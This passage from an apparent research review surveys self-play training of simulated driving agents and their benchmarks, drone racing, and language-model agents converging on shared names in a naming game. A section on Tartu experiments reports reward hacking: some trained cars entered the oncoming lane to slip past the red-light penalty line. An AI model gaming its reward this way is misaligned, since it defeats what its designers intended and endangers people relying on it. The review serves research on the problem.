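*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, Apple's driving simulator, which runs 38,400 separate worlds at once on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each world has up to 150 road users on a map of a made-up town. The researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored eight such maps to get 128. The simulated traffic covers 7.2 million km in an hour, for less than $5 per million km. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers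 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of non-stop driving. Training uses no recordings of human drivers.

In Gigaflow, a single network controls every road user. It receives the shape of the nearby road, the lanes, the traffic lights, and the position, speed and size of up to 20 neighbours, but not their destinations. Pedestrians are in effect very small vehicles that steer like cars and get their goals in the same way, so the training includes little that resembles a person waiting at a crosswalk.

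Copies of one network could easily come to depend on each other's habits, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the drivers differ. Each episode starts by randomly setting every driver's size, steering, acceleration and reward weights. The network receives these numbers for the vehicle it is controlling but not for the others. A driver with a low weight on red lights tends to run them, and a very few drivers are willing to drive against traffic. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to notice other vehicles and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

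### What the designers supplied

A driver receives a reward of 1 for each goal or waypoint it reaches. For a collision, it loses between 0 and 3, depending on its weights, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. It loses between 0 and 3 for leaving the road, and between 0 and 1 for crossing a stop line at a red light. Smaller terms reward smooth driving, forward movement and staying near the middle of the lane.

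| Behaviour | What Gigaflow supplied |
|---|---|
| Driving on the correct side | Lane directions in the map, and a penalty for driving against them |
| Staying in lane | A small reward for being near the middle |
| Not speeding | A top speed that the vehicle cannot exceed |
| Stopping at red lights | A penalty for crossing the line |
| Stopping at stop signs | Unclear |
| Merging when lanes close | Nothing specific |
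| Crossing junctions without signals | Nothing specific |

The paper is inconsistent about whether cars were penalised for running stop signs. Its main text mentions such a penalty, but the appendix defines one only for red lights. The test results suggest that the cars had some incentive to stop. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, Gigaflow's cars ran almost no stop signs, while cars that Sisask and colleagues trained with a similar reward but no stop-sign penalty ran 0.73 per kilometre on the same routes. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this is only a strong hint.

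Researchers sometimes call a behaviour emergent even though the map largely determines it. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on maps of US cities and tested them in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. These cars scored 0.747 for realism, and cars whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Wu and colleagues describe this as emergent left-hand driving, but the map supplied the direction of each lane, as with NOMAD, and here the reward also penalised driving against it.

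Merging is more likely to be a behaviour that the cars discovered. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million training steps (one step is one decision by one car), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, or about 90 million km of driving, every car got through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also saw zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns. They counted how many cars got past the obstruction but did not measure how regularly the cars alternated, so the cars may have followed a rule of taking turns or just used whatever gaps appeared.

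### Keeping red lights short

A penalty alone was not enough to make drivers obey red lights. Training discounts a reward by 0.1% for every 0.3-second step before it arrives. If a goal worth 1 lies just beyond the light, waiting 10 seconds reduces its value by about 0.03, waiting a minute by 0.18, and waiting five minutes by 0.63. A driver that loses 0.1 for running a red light would therefore wait 10 seconds but not a minute.

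Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, so that drivers with a substantial penalty for running one would never gain by doing so. In later tests, the cars also waited at much longer red lights, probably because the network has no memory, so its decisions cannot depend on how long a car has been waiting.

### What the scores measure

Gigaflow's cars beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on them. Two of the three scores don't take red lights into account, so how much the results show about traffic rules depends on the benchmark.

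| Benchmark | Test | Cost of running a red light | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1–3 km with staged hazards | Nearly as high as for hitting a car | 93 | 90 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded traffic | None | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Eight-second scenes from recorded traffic | None | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

All scores are out of 100. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the Waymax score themselves, basing it on distance covered, collisions and driving off the road. Wu and colleagues have since reached 94.2 on nuPlan, also using self-play.

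In Gigaflow's best-known test, its cars drove only among themselves, 50 to a world, and each covered more than 3 million km on average before it hit something or left the road. That is 17.5 years of continuous driving. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States.

The conditions were much easier than in training. Every driver had cautious settings, made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, and treated its own vehicle as 10 cm larger on each side. The traffic lights followed CARLA's normal pattern, and there were no random disturbances to steering or acceleration. The figure shows that copies of one network with cautious settings almost never collide with each other. It is little evidence of whether they yield or obey traffic lights, because pushing in or running a red light counted as an incident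 only if the car hit something.

### Sixty-three junctions in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues directly studied traffic rules. They had trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy the system. The map covers 436 km of lanes and marks the lines where drivers on side roads must wait. It does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated every line as a yield line and attached no reward or penalty to it.

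The network they tested had practised for 57 simulated years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored 29 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93, partly because it broke many traffic rules. On Waymax, which does not count most of those violations, it scored 96.4.

For the junction test, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the meetings, and the car on the side road, which should always have given way, did so in 41%. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one meeting, where the side-road car gave way only with its line hidden.

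Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 59 to 41 about one time in five. But the cars were not choosing at random, since 62 of the 63 meetings ended the same way without the lines. Something else, such as speed, distance or the angle of the roads, determined who went first, but the study does not identify it.

The human rule would have helped the cars little. One car has to wait, and the delay is about the same whichever car it is. Each car had an accurate view of the other, so they could work out which would go first from each other's movements. As in Pal and colleagues' simulation, the reward also did not depend on which car was at fault in a crash.

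The rule is more useful to people than to these agents, because it tells drivers who will wait even before they can see each other properly, and it works between strangers. A human driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait. In 59% of these tests the side-road car went first, which worked because the main-road car ran the same network and gave way.

### Crosswalks and stop signs

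Sisask and colleagues also placed a pedestrian at the side of the road, waiting to use a crosswalk. The car stopped in 39% of 64 such scenes. When the pedestrian walked across instead of waiting, the car stopped before the crosswalk in only 14% of the same scenes, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind in 71%.

Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, which gives a rate of 85% for walking pedestrians. But the car seems to have been trying only to avoid hitting anyone, since a driver who stopped out of politeness would hardly do so more often for people standing still. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never reacted to cars, so the car could easily predict where a walking person would go and time its approach to pass behind. Someone standing at the kerb might step out at any moment. If this reading is right, the 39%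 reflects uncertainty, and a network that predicted pedestrians better would stop less often.

The cars treated stop signs in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in the other 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Most violations were therefore harmless in themselves. The cars generally stopped when they had a reason to, but they had no reason to make the full stop that the law requires at an empty junction.

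In 127 of 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, it moved to the correct one. The designers had given the cars an incentive to do this, because the waypoints follow lanes that connect legally. Unlike careful human drivers, though, the cars changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns.

### A way round the red light

Running red lights was the cars' most frequent recorded violation in CARLA, although the reward penalised it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 cases and found that about 84% arose because CARLA defines the violation differently from the training rule. If a car had crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changed, CARLA counted a violation and the training rule did not.

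The other 16% were reward hacking, which means earning the training reward in a way the designers did not intend. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalises a car for touching that line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane, drove past the end of the line, and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

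The detour still incurred a penalty for driving against a lane's direction. With the weights used in the tests, this penalty is at most 0.025 per tenth of a second, so two seconds in the oncoming lane would add up to 0.5 at most, compared with 1 for crossing the red line. The designers wanted to keep cars out of the junction, but the reward penalised touching the line rather than entering the junction, and the cars found a way around the line with a smaller penalty.

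Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red. They are puzzled that Gigaflow's cars ran very few red lights, since as far as they can tell its lights and penalty worked nearly the same way as theirs. Evidently, not every network will find a loophole in its reward.

### Deadlocks when overtaking

The tested car also got stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios and could not finish its route. Sometimes it stopped partway through a tight turn, even when it had room to continue. In other cases, it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one. It and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time to avoid a collision but then stayed stopped.

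Under human traffic rules, the overtaking driver has to get out of the way in this situation. The trained cars learned to avoid crashes more easily than they learned which car should back up. CARLA's own vehicles follow a fixed program that did nothing to resolve the standstill. During training, the oncoming car would have been another copy of the network, which might have steered around or backed up. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars rely too heavily on others to cooperate.

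### Why some rules appear and others do not

The successes and failures in Tartu match the cars' incentives. Avoiding a collision benefits both cars, so they learn to do it without a rule about who goes first. The order matters less, as long as one car goes, so the cars settle it in their own way and have no reason to arrive at the human rule. Stopping for a waiting pedestrian only delays the driver, so, like other norms, it needs a reward or a penalty to support it.

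Under Gigaflow's reward, stopping for five seconds to let a pedestrian cross lowers the value of a goal worth 1 by less than 0.02. A penalty of a few hundredths for driving past a waiting pedestrian would therefore outweigh that loss, at least for a driver with one goal ahead.

Sisask and colleagues suggest two remedies: training larger networks for longer and writing more of the traffic code into the reward. More training might well eliminate the dangerous failures at stop signs, because the reward penalizes crashes. It seems less likely to teach courtesy, since a network better at earning this reward would also be better at avoiding unnecessary stops. Some rules are also hard to write into the reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to determine whether a car yielded at a line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human driving.

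Red lights seem to be an exception to the pattern. In the crossroads experiment of Pal and colleagues, cars learned to use signals without any penalty for ignoring them, so why did these systems need one? Part of the answer is what the lights tell a driver about the other traffic. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses two cars that meet at a junction, where each can stop or go and sees a signal of its own. The following payoffs satisfy the conditions of that game:

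| | Other car stops | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 1 |
| **Go** | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the other car obeys its signal. A driver at a red light gains 1 by going if the other light is also red, and loses 1 if it is green. Stopping at red is therefore better than going only if the other light is green more than half the time. Likewise, going on green is better than stopping only if the other light is red more than half the time. Both conditions hold at a normal junction, where one road has red while the other has green, so drivers have good reason to obey.

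If the two lights change independently, however, a driver can't tell from one light what colour the other is. The better choice at red is then also the better choice at green, so the driver gains nothing by following the signal. The training lights in all three city systems worked more or less this way. Wu and colleagues' default program changes each light separately, Sisask and colleagues' lights change at random times, and Gigaflow draws the length of each phase separately for each light. This prepares cars for faulty lights, but it also removes most of the benefit of obeying, so the penalty has to give them a reason to obey.

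Careful drivers did not make up for drivers with little incentive to avoid collisions. In training, Sisask and colleagues gave each driver a weight between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions. About 10% of drivers had a weight below 0.1, so roughly 19% of pairs included at least one such driver. These drivers were involved in 49% of collisions, which makes those pairs about four times as likely to collide as the rest. The other driver's weight made little difference.

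### Agents that punish each other

Designers can build penalties into a simulator, but people also enforce norms on each other. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied whether learning agents could learn to do this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Their agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had difficulty learning which berry had harmed them. Agents did better when eating poisonous berries was taboo, meaning other agents punished it.

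That taboo protects the agents who obey it, so it is more like a warning than a duty. Köster and colleagues also added a taboo on a harmless berry. An agent that obeys this rule gives up food and gains nothing except avoiding punishment, so the rule is a closer parallel to stopping for a pedestrian. The agents learned to comply. The pointless rule also made them learn to punish violations and respect taboos faster and more reliably, with better results in the middle stages of training. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 version of this work, explains that such rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

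The experiment supports the idea that agents will follow a rule that lowers their reward if others enforce it, but it does not show that they will invent enforcement. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) state in a conference abstract that the agents had an incentive to punish violations. The designers still had to supply a reward, though for enforcing the rule rather than obeying it.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) removed punishment. Its agents learned rules by watching experienced agents, passed them on as the population changed, and could converge on shared rules even when there were none at the start. The agents complied with whatever rules they inferred, but the paper explicitly leaves open what would motivate them to comply. A driving agent could learn from watching traffic that people stop at crosswalks and still have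 no reason to stop there.

### Pedestrians that learn too

The pedestrians in Tartu could not hesitate, wave a car through or jump back. *SHRED*, published in October 2026, trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own way of moving and their own rewards. It also placed more of the responsibility on drivers by penalizing a car twice as much for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting another car. The car's penalty for hitting a pedestrian averages about 6, before an additional amount for speed, while the pedestrian's averages only 1.25. In reality the pedestrian has far more to lose. The law compensates by putting duties on the driver, and the simulated penalties have a similar effect.

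Pedestrians also receive a penalty of between 0.5 and 2 for every second they spend on the road outside a crosswalk. A five-second crossing there therefore brings a penalty of between 2.5 and 10, usually more than the penalty for being hit by a car. If these pedestrians use crosswalks, it is because the designers penalized jaywalking so heavily.

Cars seemed to drive better after training with pedestrians and cyclists that also learned. On InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes with hazards such as jaywalkers and accident sites, these cars scored 67.5 out of 100, while cars trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. However, Wu and colleagues had already reached 70.9 on the same 80 scenes by training cars with scripted pedestrians, construction zones, crashed cars and other obstacles, so a high score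 doesn't require pedestrians that learn.

The pedestrians in *SHRED* also moved in groups, although each was rewarded only for its own progress and safety. As their number rose from 64 to 1,024, they clustered more and moved more often in the same direction as their neighbours, which resembles the lanes people form on busy streets. But they were compared with pedestrians who stood still, and they often had goals along the same road edge, so some of the alignment may come from walking along the same pavement.

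*SHRED* does not report how often cars yielded at crosswalks or junctions. It warns that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules missing from the rewards "may not emerge through self-play".

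## Self-taught drivers among drivers they did not train with

The cars in Tartu could rely on each other because they all ran the same network, but on a public street most other drivers would be people. To test how a self-taught driver handles drivers it did not train with, researchers place it in simulated traffic where other programs or recordings of human drivers control the other cars.

### One driver in seven kinds of traffic

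Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built a test of this kind, BehaviorBench. Each scene starts from the positions of real vehicles in a Waymo recording. The tested driver controls one car, and a traffic model controls the other vehicles. One set of 1,000 scenes is a random sample, and the other contains the 1,000 scenes that scored highest for interaction, with crossing paths, close approaches and dense traffic.

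Their self-play driver had trained only with copies of itself, and its reward depended only on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the test it met copies again, along with six kinds of unfamiliar traffic. Rule-based cars follow the middle of their lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead. Log replays repeat recorded driving without responding to the tested car, while SMART, a model trained on recordings to imitate human drivers, does respond to it. The other three kinds came from a separate self-play run, with reward settings that produce aggressive, normal or cautious driving.

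A driver scores zero in a scene if it misses its goal, leaves the road or has an at-fault collision, meaning one that the scoring rule attributes to it. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for driving smoothly and keeping to its lane. In the interactive scenes, the self-play driver achieved these results:

| Other vehicles | Score | Reached goal | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 59.5 | 96.9% | 0.5% |
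| Aggressive self-play cars | 58.4 | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Normal self-play cars | 54.1 | 88.8% | 3.4% |
| Imitations of people (SMART) | 48.5 | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| Rule-based cars | 46.7 | 80.2% | 4.0% |
| Cautious self-play cars | 44.3 | 76.0% | 5.9% |
| Log replays | 38.8 | 63.7% | 21.2% |

The score of 59.5 among copies of itself is low mainly because the driver drove jerkily and strayed from the middle of its lane. It still reached 97% of its goals there, compared with 80% among rule-based cars. At-fault collisions explain only a small part of that difference. In about 15% of runs among rule-based cars, the driver ran out of time or had a collision that was not counted as its fault.

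Of the cars it had not trained with, the tested driver handled the aggressive ones best. Their reward was also the most like its own, with a small penalty for collisions and none for discomfort. It did worse with the cautious cars than with the rule-based ones, perhaps because its training partners had always pressed ahead and it misjudged cars that hesitated.

However, every driver tested did worse in rule-based traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested two rule-based planners and SMART itself, and these three scored 17% to 27% lower among rule-based cars than among copies of the self-play driver. The self-play driver's own score fell by 22%, from 59.5 to 46.7. Because the other drivers had similar drops, this is weak evidence that the self-play driver had adapted too closely to copies of itself.

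The collisions are better evidence. The self-play driver's at-fault rate was eight times as high among rule-based cars as among copies of itself, while the two rule-based planners' rates rose by less than one percentage point. SMART's at-fault rate was 14.3% among rule-based cars and 3.5% among self-play cars, and its highest score came in traffic recorded from people. Each learned driver did best in the kind of traffic it had learned from.

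### What more practice did and did not fix

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the self-play driver at several stages of its training, which ran for 100 billion steps, or more than 300 years of driving. Its collision rate with copies of itself was close to zero throughout, while its rate with rule-based cars was about ten times as high and did not decline steadily. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap. Once the copies have stopped hitting each other, more training with them teaches the driver little about other cars.

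Training in more varied places helped much more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues varied the number of recorded scenes that supplied roads, starting positions and goals for self-play. The cars in training were still copies of one network, and none replayed a recorded person's driving. Among log replays in the 200 most difficult test scenes, a driver trained in 10 scenes had an at-fault collision 46% of the time, compared with 4.9% for one trained in 50,000.

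### Half an hour of human driving

The main experiment in that study added just 30 minutes of human data, in 200 nine-second recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the path of the car that made each recording, which an expert was driving by hand. They worked out how the car had moved in each tenth of a second and trained a network to predict those movements, then used this network as an anchor policy. A new driver learned by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, with the same kind of penalty for departing from the anchor that Wang and colleagues used in Singapore.

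The anchor itself drove badly. Among log replays, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the driver trained with it. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with 20 observations, a few examples were enough because the driver learned the rest through self-play.

These are the results among log replays in 10,000 new scenes:

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
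|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the small differences in the at-fault rate beyond 30 minutes are within the margin of error. Ten minutes was too little, because it lowered at-fault collisions somewhat but made collisions overall more common and reduced the number of successful runs. Even with 30 minutes, the success rate barely changed, because the cars left the road more often. For comparison, SMART had an at-fault rate of 12.5% after learning from 30 minutes of recordings and 1.6% after learning from 52 days.

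The remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much the impact changed the tested car's speed. Serious injury becomes much more likely when that change exceeds 15 mph (24 km/h), which happened in 23.3% of collisions without human data and 2.0% with it. The anchored driver had only 62 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes, so 2.0% is about one crash and the exact share is uncertain.

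In the 200 most difficult scenes, drivers with at least 30 minutes of human data had at-fault collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. This rate was about half that of drivers with no human data, but three to four times as high as in ordinary scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that short Waymo scenes contain too few difficult encounters for the drivers to practise on.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning human conventions, because the anchor also made the cars much slower. Drivers without human data finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored ones took 6.4. Self-play encourages haste because a reward is worth less the later it arrives. Along the route, the unanchored cars were on average 13 metres from where the recorded person had been at the same moment, but only 2.4 metres to the side of that person's path. They mostly went the same way as people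 but drove far too fast. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The study did not test a self-play driver with a penalty for haste and no human data, which would show how much of the benefit came from slowing down.

### A larger model of human driving

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already anchored self-play to a much larger model trained on the full Waymo dataset. This reference model receives information about the whole scene and estimates, for each car at each step, how likely a person would be to make each of 200 short movements. The driver in training receives information only about its own surroundings. It is rewarded for movements that the reference model rates as likely and penalized when its own probabilities differ from the model's. The finished driver has 65,000 adjustable parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the reference model, and runs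 roughly ten times as fast.

The anchor raised the realism score of self-play drivers from 0.710 to 0.741, while the best imitation model scored 0.766. Nearly all of the gain came from the penalty rather than the reward for likely movements.

The size of the reference model also made little difference. A version with a tenth of the parameters scored only 0.64 for realism, but drivers anchored to it still reached 0.73. As with the 30-minute result, a rough indication of how people drive seems to be enough, because self-play corrects many of the reference model's mistakes.

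Self-play can also reach similar realism without human demonstrations. On a later version of the test, *SHRED* reports scores of 0.721 for its own traffic and 0.717 for drivers trained by Chang and colleagues' method. Its designers still had to build knowledge of how people behave into the rewards.

The realism score is flawed because it rewards similarity to the recording. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated car drove straight on, stayed on the road and received a low score. The measure can even reward a driver for repeating a collision that appears in the data only because of sensor noise.

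### More varied partners

A driver might also learn to deal with strangers by meeting many kinds of partner in training. Gigaflow did this by giving its drivers different reward weights, and Distelzweig and colleagues consider the approach highly effective but expensive. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried a small version that varied three reward weights. Among their own kind, the resulting drivers collided in 4.6% of runs, compared with 1.9% for drivers trained by ordinary self-play. This suggests that a small network struggles to learn many driving styles in a short time, but the approach may still work at full scale, since Gigaflow trained for about a thousand times as many steps.

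Marvi and colleagues propose giving half of the cars in training an extra reward for confusing their three nearest neighbours. They estimate a neighbour's confusion by running its network five times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers differ. In tests with log replay on two unfamiliar datasets, drivers trained with such partners reached more goals than drivers trained by ordinary self-play. Their collision rates were about the same, at 9.5% and 9.8% compared with 9.6% and 9.7% for ordinary self-play.

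Drone racing gives a clearer example of habits that work only with particular partners. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes small drones trained to race at up to 22 metres per second. Four drones that had learned together, each with its own network, took complementary lines through the course and almost never collided. When each drone raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, presumably because copies tend to take the same line. Identical habits help on a two-way road, where all drivers need to keep to the same side, but each of these drones had learned a line that complemented the others'.

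To prevent this, Geles and colleagues trained a drone in a league of varied opponents. It raced earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time and a selection from 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Some of these policies flew as fast as they could without observing other drones. In tests against copies of themselves, with up to eight drones in the air, league-trained drones crashed 23.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for drones that had trained alone.

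That comparison overstates the value of variety, because the drones that had trained alone could not observe their opponents. Drones that had raced only earlier versions of themselves are a fairer comparison. In four-drone races, both they and the league-trained drones completed about 90% of the course. The drones trained in the varied league did better in larger groups and against opponents trained by other methods.

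The league-trained drones also raced a five-time Swiss champion, who could react to them. In four races with three drones and the champion, the drones completed 92% of the course on average and the champion 58%, with no collision between human and machine. In five one-on-one races, there was one contact. These results are encouraging, but the races were few, and the drones rarely had to negotiate with the champion because they were usually ahead. A motion-capture system also gave the drones every racer's exact position.

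Extra partners do not always help. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that adding up to ten copies of the learning driver to a mix of recorded and rule-based traffic gave no consistent advantage over training one car in that mix, even though the versions with copies trained for twice as long.

### Fixed rules with a learned backup

Distelzweig and colleagues combined their self-play driver with a rule-based planner. At each step, the planner projects other vehicles forward for four seconds at their current speed and direction. It compares 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and chooses the best. If every option would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the system simulates the self-play network's eight most likely actions for one second each and takes the one with the best result.

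| Driver, interactive scenes | Score, rule-based traffic | At-fault collisions | Score, log replays | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 24.0 | 1.7% | 20.6 | 3.1% |
| Self-play alone | 46.7 | 4.0% | 38.8 | 21.2% |
| Combined | 48.5 | 0.5% | 41.7 | 14.6% |

The planner cannot change lanes, so on its own it reached only about a quarter of its goals. The combined driver caused fewer collisions than the self-play driver but reached fewer goals. Among rule-based cars, it reached 67% of its goals, compared with 80% for the self-play driver. The combined driver still scored slightly higher because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane better.

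Simulating much more than one second ahead made the combined driver worse in interactive scenes. Its predictions assume that nobody will make room, which leads to a milder form of Trautman's freezing robot problem.

On InterPlan, the combined driver scored 43.2, while the cars in *SHRED*, which have no rule-based planner, scored 67.5. The combined driver could use only the network's single most likely action because InterPlan's simulator is slow. Even so, a gap this large suggests that better training partners can help more than adding a planner afterwards.

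### What recorded traffic cannot test

The main objection to many of these results is that a recorded driver cannot react. Suppose a car merges in front of another that is travelling 5 metres per second faster, then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If the car behind is a recording that keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres before the speeds match. If its driver slows down at the same gentle rate, it shrinks by only 3.1 metres. Merging into a five-metre gap therefore causes a crash in log replay, but not when a reasonably attentive person is driving the car behind.

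Log replay can also make a driver look better than it is. If the recorded person slowed down to let the original car in, they will slow down in the replay whatever the tested car does. In both cases, the test measures how well the car fits a recording, without any negotiation with the other driver.

In BehaviorBench, the self-play driver had at-fault collisions in 21.2% of interactive scenes when the other drivers were recordings of people, but in only 4.6% when they were SMART's imitations of people, which can brake. Much of the higher figure may therefore arise because the recordings could not react. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) likewise reports many collisions when a car leaves its recorded path while the surrounding traffic replays logs, and far fewer when learned models control that traffic.

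A driver can do well on the replay test even if it never trained with cars that react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers entirely among log replays. Their at-fault rate among replays was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than that of any driver trained with an anchor, but it rose to 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of themselves controlled the other cars.

Cornelisse and colleagues say nobody yet knows how well their results carry over to real roads. They also tested their drivers among copies of themselves and among rule-based cars, both of which react to other cars. Among rule-based cars in the most difficult scenes, 30 minutes of human data lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, compared with 4.9% to 2.6% among log replays. The success rate among rule-based cars did not improve. The human data therefore helped most among recorded people, but these tests cannot show how the drivers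 would negotiate with real people, since rule-based cars do not behave like people either.

Another reply is to count only at-fault collisions, which leaves out cases such as a recorded car running into the tested car from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues add that some of the remaining collisions were practically unavoidable because a recorded car cut in too late. But the fault rules in both studies depend mainly on which car drove into which and ignore right of way. If a car pulls out of a side road and another hits its side, the car that pulled out is usually not at fault under these rules, although a police officer would probably say it was.

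BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights, and Cornelisse and colleagues do not list them among their drivers' inputs. A recorded person crossing on green may therefore meet a tested car that cannot detect that its own light is red.

Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play driver also had more collisions among rule-based cars and imitations of people, which do react to other cars. The evidence for their central claim, that the driver had adapted too closely to its own kind, therefore does not depend on log replay.

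Log replay does have a use in training. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a car for staying close to a recorded expert's path. That path might no longer be sensible if the surrounding cars reacted to the learner, so with this reward they have to repeat the recording too. However, a driver trained this way gets no practice in influencing others.

Researchers are trying to replace recorded traffic with simulated traffic that reacts more like people. *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses learned drivers in place of rule-based ones. Chang and colleagues evaluated 38 driving systems in traffic made up of their anchored drivers, and the results agreed less with log replay than results from an imitation model's traffic. They take this as a sign that their traffic reacts more, although unrealistic traffic would also lower the agreement.

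The most direct solution is to put a person in the simulator. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets someone drive a car among automated ones, cut in front of them and stop. However, its evaluation replays a recording of the human-driven car so that each automated driver faces the same challenge. The person therefore still could not respond to what the automated drivers did.

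## Language-model agents that settle on shared names

The drivers in those tests had finished learning before they met unfamiliar traffic. Language models can adapt to each other without further training, because a program can add a record of earlier encounters to the prompt, the text a model responds to. Researchers have used this to study how groups of language-model agents settle on the same name, a choice as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on.

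### The naming game

The naming game is a coordination game that Luc Steels developed to test whether a language could organise itself. *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods* credits Baronchelli and colleagues with a simpler version in 2006. In that version, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), each agent starts with an empty list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one, and sends it to a listener. If the listener's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list.

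Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models. Their program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same set without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt contains the rules, the agent's score and its last five rounds, including what its partners chose. It describes a game with a single partner and never mentions a group. Every agent in a group runs on the same model, so the agents differ only in the rounds they remember.

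For a game with two letters, Q and M, the researchers measured how agents built on Llama 3.1 choose in their first three rounds. New agents choose each letter about half the time. After a match they repeat their letter 99% of the time, and after a mismatch they switch to their partner's letter 97% of the time. With four agents, a run could go like this:

| Meeting | Choices | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
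| 1 | A: Q, B: M | −50 each | First choices |
| 2 | C: M, D: M | +100 each | First choices |
| 3 | A: M, C: M | +100 each | A switches after its mismatch, C repeats |
| 4 | B: Q, D: M | −50 each | B switches after its mismatch, D repeats |
| 5 | A: M, B: M | +100 each | B has failed with both letters and picks M (85% likely) |
| 6 | C: M, D: Q | −50 each | D switches after meeting Q (84% likely) |
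| 7 | B: M, D: M | +100 each | Both have met M more often than Q |

The measurements do not cover choices by agents with longer histories, so the last row assumes that each agent chooses the letter it has seen more often. By then all four have seen M more often than Q, so they settle on M as their shared letter.

In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter by the 15th round of meetings, while groups built on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed after a similar number of rounds. No agent was rewarded for agreement across the whole group.

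### Preferences that appear only in groups

Flint Ashery and colleagues then compared what single agents chose with what groups chose. They also tested how many committed agents, which always use one letter, were needed to overturn a group's established letter.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
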